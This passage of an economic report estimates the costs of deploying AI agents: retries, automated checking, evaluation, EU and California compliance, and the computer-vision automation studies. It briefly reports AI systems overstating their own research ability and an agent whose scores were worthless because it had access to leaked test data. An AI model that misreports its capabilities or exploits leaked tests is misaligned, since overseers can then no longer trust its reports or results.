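With a 50% success rate, five attempts produce at least one success 97% of the time, but a person or a program still has to identify a successful attempt. Voting avoids this by taking the answer that most attempts agree on. For three attempts, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which raises an 80% success rate to 90%, and five attempts raise it to 94%. Voting suits short answers, such as whether a policy covers a burst pipe, but not long reports, which seldom match word for word. It can also reduce accuracy when a model is usually wrong. If there are two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, a vote of three is right only 35% of the time.

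Voting becomes more attractive as tokens get cheaper. At $1 per attempt, voting across three attempts lowers the cost of the $100 claim from $41 to about $33, but at $10 it would raise the cost from $50 to about $60. The break-even price is about $4.80 per attempt, so a fall in token prices can make extra reliability worth buying as well as reduce the bill for the same work.

In practice, attempts by one model are far from independent. In *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others*, Fable 5 solved 55.3% of tasks on one attempt and 67.6% within five. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 55.3% chance of success, five attempts would solve 98%. The open-weight model GLM5.2 went from 45.6% to 59.2%, compared with the 95% expected under independence. This gap can arise without one failure causing the next, because repeated attempts help little on tasks beyond the model's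 ability.

For the $100 claim, Fable 5's gain of 12.3 points would save an average of $12.30 in rework. Four more attempts at $1 each would cost $4, so repetition would save money if a program can pick out the right attempt. If a handler has to review each attempt for $20, repetition would cost more than it saves, because the four extra reviews on the 32.4% of claims where all five attempts fail would alone add about $26 to the average claim.

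Combining models from different companies does not fully solve the problem. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a test of agents on tasks governed by company policies. When models from two labs failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. More expensive models did not reliably do better. Fable 5 led the test at $4.24 a task across five runs, ahead of Opus 4.7 at $7.22 and GPT-5.5 at $5.39. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it has an interest in finding gaps that spending more on models does not close.

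These results cast doubt on the most favourable column of the GDPval estimates. The 1.63-fold saving for GPT-5 is calculated on the assumption that a professional can keep asking for new attempts, each with the same 39% chance of success. At the other extreme, the model might always succeed on 39% of tasks and never on the rest. A second attempt would then add $53 to the average cost without any benefit, erasing nearly all the saving from the first. Real cases lie between these extremes, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional can adjust the request after a failure and review the next attempt faster.

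Retries work best against accidents, such as a crashed tool or a slip in arithmetic. They do little when the model lacks a fact or misreads a rule, because the next attempt has the same problem. The insurer can find out which kind of failure is more common by running the agent five times on each of 100 old claims. If most failures are on claims that the agent sometimes gets right, retries are worth paying for. The benefit may shrink as models improve and have fewer of the accidents that Sobel counted, since those are the failures that retries fix.

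### Automatic checking

Those who expect overhead to fall can point out that AI can also do the review. When tokens are cheap, an organisation can afford to have a second model check every output and send only the doubtful ones to a person, so a lower token price reduces the cost of review too.

Suppose the claims agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a checking model that costs $1 per claim flags 90% of the bad results and 10% of the good ones. Handlers then review only 26% of claims. The average cost per claim is $25.20 ($1 for the agent, $1 for the checker, $5.20 for review and $18 for redoing bad results), compared with $41 when handlers review every claim. But 2% of claims now go out with an error and no human review. If handlers would have caught all of those errors, automatic checking is cheaper only while a missed error costs less than about $790. The insurer might use automatic checking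 for burst pipes and keep full human review for serious injuries.

The success of automated checking depends largely on how easily a machine can verify the work. A program can easily find many faults in software and documents by running the code or displaying the page. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. A fault that had affected more than half of its PDF files disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. If human work costs $361 per task, that increase avoids about $18 of it per task, more than 20 times what GPT-5 cost to run. However, 64% of its PowerPoint files still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%.

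Judgements of overall quality are harder to automate. The GDPval team trained a model to choose the better of two deliverables, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time. Two human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The automatic grader thus came close to the human level at a much lower cost, but the team does not consider it a full substitute for experts. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a grader catches rare, expensive errors. A grader could match experts on style and layout and still miss a wrong diagnosis that occurs once in a hundred cases.

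The results are least encouraging for open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars of computing. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise" when asked if it can do such work. An organisation that relied on the agent's own account would pay for the failed research and might then act on it.

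Errors that models share also limit what a checker can catch. If the checker misreads a policy in the same way as the agent, it approves the mistake, and lower token prices only make the faulty check cheaper. A checker is more useful when it has information that the agent lacked, such as a table of usual repair prices, or when it applies an exact test.

Forecasts therefore need different rates of decline in review costs for different kinds of work. A forecaster can assume that the cost of reviewing work with an exact test falls roughly in line with the token price. For work that calls for judgement, it is safer to start with the time people now spend on review and reduce it only as measured error rates fall. If 60% of the insurer's review time goes on sums, dates and policy limits that software could check at almost no cost, the $20 review falls to about $8 and stays there until models can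 be trusted with the rest.

The insurer can measure how reliable the checker is by having handlers review a random sample of the claims it approved. If they find ten errors in a sample of 500, the true error rate among approved claims probably lies between 1% and 4%. At $20 per review, the sample costs $10,000, which is 10 cents per claim for an insurer with 100,000 claims a year and $1 per claim for one with 10,000.

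## Estimating the cost of evaluation and legal compliance

Before the insurer can decide how much human review its claims agent needs, it has to measure how often the agent fails. It may then have to prove that failure rate, for example to a regulator or a business client. This work has its own costs, which are split among different parties and increase with different factors.

| Activity | Who pays | What makes the cost grow |
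|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | The supplier for general tests, the deploying organisation for tests on its own work | Each new model or major change |
| Monitoring in use | The deploying organisation | The number of tasks it samples and checks |
| Proving compliance | The company that sells the system, and the deploying organisation for its own duties | Mostly fixed per organisation, with a smaller amount per product |

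### What a test run costs

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests AI agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. They tested each combination of model and agent software only once per benchmark. Testing each combination five times to see how consistent the agents are would cost about $200,000.

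In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) reports that testing one agent on most of the leaderboard costs a median of about $800 in model charges. The median was $22 for the fifty airline customer service tasks, the closest to claims handling, while a single run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost as much as $2,829. The cost depends on the agent software as well as the model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison of agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. Developers also test an agent repeatedly while building it, and *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that many cannot afford frequent testing because it takes dozens of runs at several hundred dollars each.

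Testers can save money by running fewer tasks. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, doesn't help rank the agents, so Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks and barely changed the ranking, but the remaining tasks predicted the agents' actual scores much less well, especially when the agent software was new. The insurer could therefore use a short test to choose between two agents, but would need the full one to check whether the winner meets its standard. The saving also depends on which tasks remain. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), running a fifth of the tasks in a coding benchmark cost $41–80, compared with about $225 for all of them.

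### Test cases and grading

These bills consist of model charges, so they fall with the token price, but the cost of having experts write and grade the tests does not. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that the GDPval office tasks took at least $566,296 of expert time to create, or $429 per task. The calculation multiplies 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations by five reviews per task, 109 minutes per review and the average wage. It leaves out the time experts spent writing the first drafts. The estimate is rough because 109 minutes is how long experts took to review a model's work, not a draft task. GPT-5 could attempt the whole set for about $1,000, at 76 cents per task.

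The organisation can reuse test cases, but has to pay for grading each time. If experts grade one model's work on 220 GDPval tasks at $86 per task, the grading costs about $19,000, compared with $167 for the model. Evaluation in other fields also takes many hours of expert time. Legal experts spent an average of three hours on each item of *PLawBench* (2026), and *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites a coding benchmark that took more than 40 hours per task.

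Suppose the insurer runs its agent five times on each of 300 old claims, using 20 cents of tokens per run, and a handler grades one result per claim at $20 each. The tokens cost $300 and the grading costs $6,000. A tenfold fall in the token price would lower the total cost of the test by only $270, from $6,300 to $6,030.

Showing that an agent is more reliable takes a larger test. If an agent makes no serious error on 300 claims, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer needs about 3,000 claims without a serious error, which cost $60,000 to grade. Comparing similar agents also takes large tests. If two agents each succeed on about 80% of claims, and the insurer tries each on a different set of 300, it cannot reliably detect a difference of less than about six percentage points. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) also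 warns that benchmarks may not distinguish between coding agents, which makes it hard to know whether a more expensive agent is worth its price.

AI can reduce the cost of writing tests where answers are easy to check. The pipeline in *MMBench-Live* (2026) updates a set of about 6,000 questions about images for about $30 in one or two hours. Doing this by hand typically costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars and takes a month or two. Human reviewers found that 96% of sampled answers were correct, which suggests that about 240 of the 6,000 are wrong. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* describes another automated pipeline, which turned 338 coding sessions into 242 finished tasks.

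Experts still do much of the checking for professional work. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an AI agent screens the tasks that experts write, but two people then review every task that passes in full. The insurer probably falls between this and fully automated checking. Its old claims provide test cases at almost no cost, and a program can compare payments, but someone has to judge whether an unusual settlement was fair.

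### Why a new model needs new tests

A new model can have a higher average score than the old one and still fail on cases that the old one handled. For example, the success rate might rise from 80% to 85% even though the new model misreads handwritten invoices that the old one read correctly. The insurer needs to find such failures before it switches, so it has to repeat the test for each model it considers.

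The insurer may also need to retest when it has changed nothing itself. Kapoor and colleagues found that some suppliers replace a model without notice while keeping its name, and that resellers may supply compressed versions, which can behave differently. A change to OpenAI's interface also broke several of their agents. A short weekly test would catch many such changes, and the insurer could run the full test only when the short one shows a difference.

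Two full tests a year would cost the insurer $12,600, or 13 cents per claim at 100,000 claims a year and $1.26 at 10,000. Testing can also keep small users on expensive models. In the earlier example, an insurer with 10,000 claims a year would spend $4,000 on engineering to switch to a cheaper model, then save $1,800 a year on tokens. If it also has to pay for a full test, the switch costs about $10,000 and takes more than five years to pay off.

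Monitoring repeats part of the testing on live work. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites an estimate that running evaluations can take 10–15% of an organisation's budget for model use. For an insurer that spends $20,000 a year on tokens, that is $2,000–3,000. The estimate covers only model charges, so the insurer has to add the cost of any time handlers spend checking samples.

### The cost study behind the EU AI Act

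Compliance costs are harder to observe than testing costs, so forecasters rely mostly on official estimates. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by risk and puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess students. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission, estimated the cost of the draft law.

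The estimate is for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. Based on standard time estimates from the German government, record-keeping, checking data and other paperwork would take 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Overseeing the system would take a fifth of an employee's time, at €12,800, while security tests would cost €5,000 and data €500. The total is €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. This share was expected to drop to 11% by 2025 if companies already did some of the work as normal practice.

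The result depends heavily on the wage. Most of the experts Renda and colleagues consulted about a related part of the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff. Doubling the wage would raise the yearly cost to about €53,000, or 31% of the same €170,000.

A company may also have to prove that it meets the requirements. One way is to set up a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for developing and checking products, and have outside auditors inspect it. Renda and colleagues based their estimate of the cost on medical devices, where software makers already undergo such audits, using a Philips expert's example of a 100-person firm bringing one device to market. Setting up the system and getting the first product approved would cost €193,000–330,050, and upkeep would cost €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. A firm that already had a quality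 system would pay €117,750–174,800 to adapt it and get the product approved.

### How the estimate became €31 billion

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to argue that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that his estimate grossly exaggerated the cost. Adding up the study's yearly figures, all from its high forecast of AI spending, shows where the difference comes from.

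| Assumptions | Cost to the EU, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system must comply, and no company already does any of the work | €31.3 billion |
| Only 10% of systems must comply | €3.1 billion |
| 10% must comply, and companies already do some of the work | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus the cost of outside approval | €4.4 billion |

The draft law put most duties only on high-risk systems, so €31 billion is not a reasonable estimate of its cost. But the 10% share of systems counted as high-risk is also an assumption. The Commission expected 5–15%, and the cost rises in proportion to that share.

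Mueller also warned that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied that he had probably added the top of the set-up range to a year of upkeep, and that only companies without a quality system would pay that much. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff called it misleading to count the cost of a quality system, because most companies that make AI systems already have one. It is less certain that small software firms do, since Renda and colleagues reported that new medical device rules were making many software-only companies certify a quality system for the first time.

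### What the law requires in late 2026

Most of the AI Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but those for high-risk systems did not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, changed the timetable. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Companies' current spending on these rules is therefore for preparation.

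Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly buy time. At 8% interest, postponing a cost of €193,000 by 16 months saves a company about €19,000. The amendment also simplifies documentation and quality management requirements for smaller firms and caps some fines, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

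California issued rules on automated decisions about consumers together with rules on privacy risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The package took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. The audits are due between 2028 and 2030, with the latest date for the smallest businesses, according to the National Law Review.

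The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) estimates that its whole package of regulations will cost 52,326 businesses $4.8 billion over ten years. CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a typical business will pay $6,058–65,312 initially and then $20,431 a year. If every business paid the yearly amount for ten years, the total would exceed $10 billion, so many businesses presumably do not have to meet all the requirements. A forecaster therefore needs to know which requirements apply to a firm before using the typical figure.

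The California Privacy Protection Agency expected its 2024 draft rules to cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, of which $0.8 billion was for automated decisions. CalChamber (2024), a business lobby, called even that total seriously understated, partly because the agency assumed too few businesses would be affected. The agency then narrowed the rules, which reduced the estimated first-year cost by 64%. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* reports that the ten-year estimate fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion. Political decisions can therefore change compliance costs more in a few months than years of improvements in tools might.

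### One compliance bill at three volumes

Suppose a company spends €193,000 on a quality system and product approval, the low end of the European estimate. Spread over five years, that is €38,600 a year. Annual upkeep of €71,400 brings the cost of compliance to €110,000 a year, regardless of the volume of work.

| Tasks per year | Compliance cost per task | Token cost per task | Saving on the two together if tokens were free |
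|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | €110 | €0.20 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | €1.10 | €0.20 | 15% |
| 10 million | €0.011 | €0.20 | 95% |

The typical yearly cost of compliance in California is $20,431. Spread over a year's tasks, that would be $20.43 per task at 1,000 tasks, 20 cents at 100,000 and 0.2 cents at 10 million. Compliance alone may therefore cost more than having a person do the work at 1,000 tasks a year, but a forecaster could almost ignore it at 10 million.

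A small organisation avoids most of this cost by buying a system instead of building one, because the draft Act required a quality system only from providers of high-risk AI. If a supplier spreads the €110,000 over 500 insurers with 1,000 claims each, the cost per claim rises by only 22 cents. The insurers still have their own duties, such as overseeing the system. Small firms that build high-risk AI bear the most from the fixed cost when they have few customers to spread it over.

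### A brake on small firms, or protection against losses

Official estimates suggest that compliance costs weigh most on small firms. Renda and colleagues treated about half of set-up and audit costs as fixed. By their figures, a firm with 50 employees and no quality system pays €216,000–319,000 in the first year, while one with 100 employees pays €264,400–401,450. The smaller firm therefore pays about 60% more per employee. In California, a small business pays $16,377 a year in continuing costs, 80% of what a typical business pays. The EU's amending regulation describes the burden as "heavier than expected" and attributes this to late standards and the slow creation of national supervisors.

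It is less clear how many small firms these costs will deter. Some firms told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid making regulated systems, and Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, warned that building a quality system from scratch could hold back start-ups. Mueller predicted that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20%. Nobody can test these expectations yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply until late 2027.

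Others regard compliance as spending that prevents losses. The CPPA estimates that California's package will bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, about 59 times its cost. However, the benefits it quantified come from less cybercrime, so the estimate is of little use for judging the rules on automated decisions. It also depends on how much crime the rules prevent. An early calculation, in CPPA (2024), assumed a 10% reduction in some cybercrimes, worth about $2 billion in the first year. The costs of privacy rules are easier to count than the benefits, as the agency points out, but that does not make its estimate reliable.

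There is more direct evidence that testing finds expensive mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues used AI to search the records of their test runs and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one agent had access to leaked test data, which made its results worthless. An organisation that looked only at the scores could have missed both problems.

Whether prevention pays for itself also depends on volume. If a serious error costs €1,000, a compliance programme that costs €110,000 a year has to prevent 110 errors a year to break even. That is about one claim in 900 for an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, but more than one in ten for an insurer with 1,000.

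Compliance can also bring in customers. Renda and colleagues report that companies in some industries effectively need a quality system to sell their products, and that many firms obtain international certificates that the law does not require. This suggests that buyers value proof of quality, but legal requirements may not increase total adoption, since certified firms may only be taking customers from uncertified ones.

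### Standards, shared work and AI-written documents

Technical standards should lower compliance costs by specifying what is sufficient to comply. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding European standard. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Commission warned that such delays could significantly increase costs. The standards bodies published the first standard, which covers quality management systems, only in October 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured savings. Most of the others are still in development.

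Shared software has already reduced the work of setting up tests. Before the Princeton leaderboard, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and Kapoor and colleagues cut this to hours with common software. There is less evidence that sharing compliance work saves money. Participants in the EU study suggested platforms on which small firms could share the cost of a quality system, and pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for such firms. Neither the proposal nor the example came with figures on savings.

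AI can draft compliance documents, but drafting is a small part of the European estimate. Documentation accounts for €13,200 of the €193,000 in the low case and €33,200 of the €330,050 in the high case, so eliminating its cost would save 7–10%. About a third of the money goes to outside auditors and reviewers, and most of the rest pays for setting up procedures. AI could help with that work too, though the company would still have to follow the procedures and the auditors would still have to accept the result. A cautious forecast would keep these costs constant in the base case, add a case in which they fall, and change both when new rules take effect.

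## From cost to adoption: the computer-vision studies

After adding integration, review, testing and compliance to the cost of the model, a forecaster next estimates which firms will adopt the system at that total cost. Forecasters usually start with a threshold rule, under which a firm adopts a system when it costs less than the labour it replaces. The rule covers one firm and one task, so to apply it to an industry, a forecaster also needs to know how much each firm spends on labour for the task. When the system's cost falls, the only new adopters are firms whose labour cost lies between the old system cost and the new one.

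### Minimum viable scale

Fixed costs make the threshold depend on volume. Minimum viable scale is the volume of work at which an AI system's average cost equals the cost of human labour for the same task:

n* = F / (h − v)

F is the yearly fixed cost, h is the labour cost per task, and v is the AI cost per task, including tokens and human checking. The insurer budgeted $180,000 a year for the fixed costs of integration. If AI saves $3 a claim after tokens and checking, the minimum viable scale is 60,000 claims a year. Free tokens would save another 20 cents a claim and lower the minimum to 56,250. Halving the fixed costs instead would lower it to 30,000 and give every insurer with between 30,000 and 60,000 claims a year a reason to adopt.

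*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of their duties. A computer-vision system, made up of a camera and software that interprets its images, could in principle spot spoiled ingredients. But the labour spent on this task is worth only about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to build and maintain. The same system could be worth its cost to an industrial bakery with hundreds of bakers.

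### The 414 tasks and the worker survey

Earlier studies had mostly measured exposure, meaning whether AI could technically do a task. Svanberg and colleagues added the cost comparison for American businesses outside farming, using 2022 wages and 2023 computing prices. Their results reflect AI costs just before general-purpose models that can read images came into wide use.

They took their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and nearly 20,000 tasks. They picked 190 kinds of activity that software might do by sight, checked 1,922 combinations of task and activity by hand, and kept 414 that exist in the businesses they studied. They left out tasks that need much more than vision, such as flying an aircraft, and tasks whose criteria change each time, such as checking how costumes look on stage. About 36% of jobs included at least one vision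 task, but these tasks accounted for only 1.6% of all pay.

The accuracy requirements came from an online survey of people familiar with the work. Respondents gave the highest error rate at which a worker would still count as qualified. They also said whether anyone already recorded suitable images and results, and how expensive it would be to start. The survey collected an average of nine answers per task. The researchers found nobody familiar with 33 of the tasks, so for those they used the average required accuracy of the other tasks, 92%.

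A system that only just meets the required accuracy provides about the same benefit as an acceptable worker, so the study could compare costs alone. It did not count other advantages, such as the ease of running a camera through a night shift.

### The cost equation

In slightly simplified notation, the cost of a system over its life is

C = B + D + T + Σ [(U + kD′)/(1 + d)^t + (R + kT′)/((1 + d)(1 + g))^t], for t = 0 to L − 1

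| Term | Meaning | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| B | Engineers' work to build the system | $1,765,000 |
| U | Engineers' work to maintain it, per year | $242,840 |
| D, D′ | Training images, at the start and at each retraining | Number of images times a price of $0 to about $21 each |
| T, T′ | Computing for training, at the start and at each retraining | 34 cents per chip-hour |
| R | Computing to run the system for a year | $800 per full-time worker replaced |
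| k | Retrainings per year | 1 |
| L | Life of the system | 5 years |
| d | Interest rate after inflation | 5% |
| g | Yearly improvement in computing prices | 0.22 |

Only computing gets cheaper over the system's life. The study describes g as a 22% yearly fall in cost, although dividing by 1.22 gives a fall of 18%.

Engineering is the largest cost for most firms. Building and maintaining the system for five years costs about $2.87 million in present value, equivalent to $631,000 a year. Each baker does $2,880 worth of checking a year, so a bakery would need about 220 bakers to justify that expense, before paying for data or computing.

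Data costs rise steeply with accuracy. Under the study's formula, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many images. If 12,000 images give 92% accuracy, 96% takes almost 4 million. At 16 cents an image, the study's price for cheap data, the cost rises from about $1,900 to about $620,000.

Computing, by contrast, costs very little. Running the system for the five bakers would cost $240 a year, and Svanberg and colleagues consider this an upper limit because a chip works much faster than a person. Their formula gives a cost of $1.20 for training once on a million images. It probably understates the computation required, because image networks use many of their parameters repeatedly on each picture. But even a cost a hundred times higher would be small compared with the cost of engineering.

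The labour cost is the wage plus 45% for benefits and other employer costs, multiplied by the task's share of the job and the number of workers who do it. Svanberg and colleagues had no direct data on how many people in each firm do each job, so they assumed that a typical workplace employs ten occupations in equal numbers. This assumption understates the number of workers who do the main job in a specialised firm, such as a laboratory where half the staff examine slides.

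### What was worth automating

Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating when each firm built its own system. That was 0.4% of all pay. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Even a firm the size of Walmart would find about 15% of its vision work too small to automate. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, explained that there typically aren't enough workers doing a given task to justify building a system for it, as Stackpole reports in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*

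| Assumption | Share of vision pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, one system per firm | 23% |
| Any single cost assumption at its most favourable value | 33% at most |
| System worth twice as much as the worker's output | 30% |
| Free data and computing, small engineering team | 49% |
| One system serves the whole economy | 88% |

In the test most relevant to component prices, cutting the price of cloud computing by 71%, from 34 to 10 cents an hour, barely changed the result because computing was such a small part of the total cost. Accuracy requirements, data and engineering all mattered more. Model costs in office work can be just as small relative to labour. For example, GPT-5 cost about 11 cents per hour of expert work on the GDPval tasks.

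The small-team case assumes that a firm gets its data and computing free and needs only two part-time engineers, who cost $165,000 for the build and $122,840 a year afterwards. These assumptions more than double the share of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating, but half is still not worth automating. Over five years the team costs about $723,000 in present value, more than three quarters of it for maintenance. The bakery would need 56 bakers to justify that cost.

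This case also shows how much the cost of data matters. In the low-cost engineering test, the researchers cut only engineering costs, to a fifth of their original level, or about $574,000 over five years if the cut applies to both building and maintenance. That is less than the small team costs, yet neither this cut nor any other single change raised the share above 33%. Most of the further rise to 49% must therefore come from free data, since computing was already cheap.

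### One system for many firms

If a supplier could spread the fixed costs of one system over everybody in the country who does a given task, tasks that account for 88% of vision pay would be worth automating, even if systems cost no less to build. Most of this gain would remain if the costs were shared only within industry groups. For the bakery, engineering that costs $631,000 a year would cost $631 a year per bakery if 1,000 bakeries shared it.

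The 88% is an upper bound, because the calculation compares the cost of one system with the total labour cost of all its possible users. It leaves out what each customer pays to connect the system and what the supplier pays to find customers. If installation and support cost each small bakery $15,000 a year, no bakery would buy the system, even if many could share the software.

Svanberg and colleagues list further obstacles. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, although O*NET puts both under one task. Firms may refuse to share the images a supplier needs for training. Selling is also slow, and they cite a success rate of about 20% for sales attempts in business software. In simulations, firms could automate a large share of vision work within a decade if the scale of shared systems grew by 20% a year, but reaching the full potential took several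 decades at 5% growth.

### Why exponential cost falls brought linear gains

When system cost falls by a steady percentage, adoption rises by a roughly constant number of percentage points each year, because the labour cost of a task varies enormously between firms. In the study, some tasks are not worth a $1,000 system, while others would justify one costing more than $100 million.

Suppose vision pay is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, so that as much of it lies between $1,000 and $10,000 as between $10 million and $100 million. The range covers five tenfold steps, so each tenfold fall in system cost makes another 20% of the pay worth automating. If system cost falls by 50% a year, a tenfold fall takes 3.3 years and the share rises by about six percentage points a year. If it falls by 20% a year, a tenfold fall takes ten years and the share rises by about two points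 a year. At 10% a year, a tenfold fall takes 22 years and the share rises by about one point a year.

An even spread is a simplification, but firm sizes follow a similar pattern. Under Zipf's law, which the researchers applied to the largest firms, a size band with firms ten times larger has about a tenth as many of them, so each band employs about the same number of people. A falling cost threshold passes through these bands at a steady pace.

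The study's own projections start in 2022 and follow much the same pattern as this example. If system cost falls 50% a year, half of vision pay becomes worth automating by 2026, although people can still do some tasks more cheaply in 2042. In the peak years of that scenario, firms automate 6–8% of vision pay a year. If the cost falls 20% a year, the process takes decades, and at 10% a year, less than half of vision pay is worth automating by 2042. All three projections assume that firms automate as soon as it pays, so any delay would slow adoption further.

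These rates apply to a system's whole cost, not to token prices. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, in which some of the researchers summarise the work, warns that data and staff costs could become the bottleneck. The record of solar power and business software supports a fall in overhead of up to about 12–15% a year, which would put most firms between the two slower projections. The 50% projection requires AI to take over much of the engineering.

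### Choosing how much of a task to automate

Svanberg and colleagues treated each task as all or nothing. In March 2026 Wensu Li and several of the same researchers dropped that assumption in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. In their model a firm chooses how accurate to make its system, and people do whatever the system cannot. The firm minimises

total cost = [1 − δ r(a)] W + κ(a)

where W is the original labour cost of the task, δ is the part of the task that depends on vision, a is the system's accuracy, r(a) is the share of the visual work it saves, and κ(a) is what a system of that accuracy costs. The firm should keep improving the system until another small gain in accuracy costs more than the labour it saves. If that happens before the system is as accurate as a worker, partial automation costs least.

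Li and colleagues estimated κ by training an image model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. In a task with two categories, such as defective or sound, a small system saved 80% of the visual work. A larger one saved 91%, but took about 100 times as much computing to train. With 500 categories, the same two systems saved 35% and 75%.

The link from accuracy to labour, r(a), uses entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty a decision has to resolve. Suppose a worker has to identify which of eight equally likely parts a customer has photographed. That takes three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities. If the AI narrows the choice to two parts, one question remains, so it has saved two thirds of the work. In general,

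r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the AI has done its part, and H_req is what remains when a worker has done the task to the usual standard.

The formula assumes that human time falls in proportion to uncertainty. Psychologists have found such a relation in quick choices since the 1950s, but the relation is less certain for long tasks. The formula also leaves out the time needed to check the AI's suggestions. A handler who does not trust a shortlist of two may still look at all eight parts. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate. The estimated labour savings are therefore probably too high for work that people have to review in full.

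### Why the answer depends on scale

At the level of individual firms, automation was cost-effective for 10.8% of the pay for visual work, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, but the few that would are so large that they account for a noticeable share of pay.

Partial automation often costs a single firm the least. Suppose a firm spends $2 million a year on simple visual inspection. Moving from the small system to the larger one would save it another $214,000, or 10.7% of that spending. If the extra accuracy costs $500,000 a year, the firm should keep the small system and have inspectors do the rest. A firm that spends $20 million would save another $2.14 million, so it should buy the larger system.

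For the same reason, partial automation almost disappears when many firms share a system. If one system serves the whole economy, it is cost-effective to save 99.6% of the pay for visual work, and full automation accounts for 95.8%. When each system serves one industry group, systems that only partly automate the visual work still do 93% of it on average. Li and colleagues say partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but in their results this holds mainly for firms that build systems for their own use. Full automation here also covers only the visual part of a task, so a mechanic would still have to listen to the engine.

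The 10.8% is not directly comparable with the earlier 23%. Li and colleagues counted only the visual part of each task. They also made three changes that make a system more expensive: they raised engineering costs to 2024 prices, asked about workers' typical error rate instead of the worst acceptable one, and allowed for 1,000 rounds of trial training during development.

The case for partial automation depends on each further gain in accuracy costing more than the last. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models the same choice with costs proportional to the work assigned. In its basic model, the whole task goes to either the person or the AI, whichever is cheaper after allowing for risk. The two share a task only if their costs tie or a rule requires human involvement. For claims handling, a forecaster therefore has to check whether the last few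 points of accuracy cost more than the first.

### How well the estimates hold up

The weakest number in both studies is the cost of engineering. Both take it from the IBM forecasting project alone, which did not involve images, and apply it to every task. Six IBM engineers, at $40,000 a month each, account for 82% of the $1.765 million build cost. If they had cost the same as the client's own engineers, $16,666 a month, the build would have cost about $925,000. Svanberg and colleagues address this by testing costs from a fifth of the original figure to double, and with the small-team case. The 23% figure is much less secure than the broad conclusion that most vision work was not worth automating, which holds in most of these tests, though only narrowly in the small-team case.

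The first study's cost formula is also based on data that stop at 95% accuracy, while about 40% of the tasks require more. Under the formula, halving the error rate multiplies the data required by 320, so a small mistake in the exponent greatly changes the estimated cost of these tasks. Svanberg and colleagues tried formulas from other research but describe the outcome inconsistently. They report no substantial change in their robustness section, but say in their limitations section that the effects can be more substantial.

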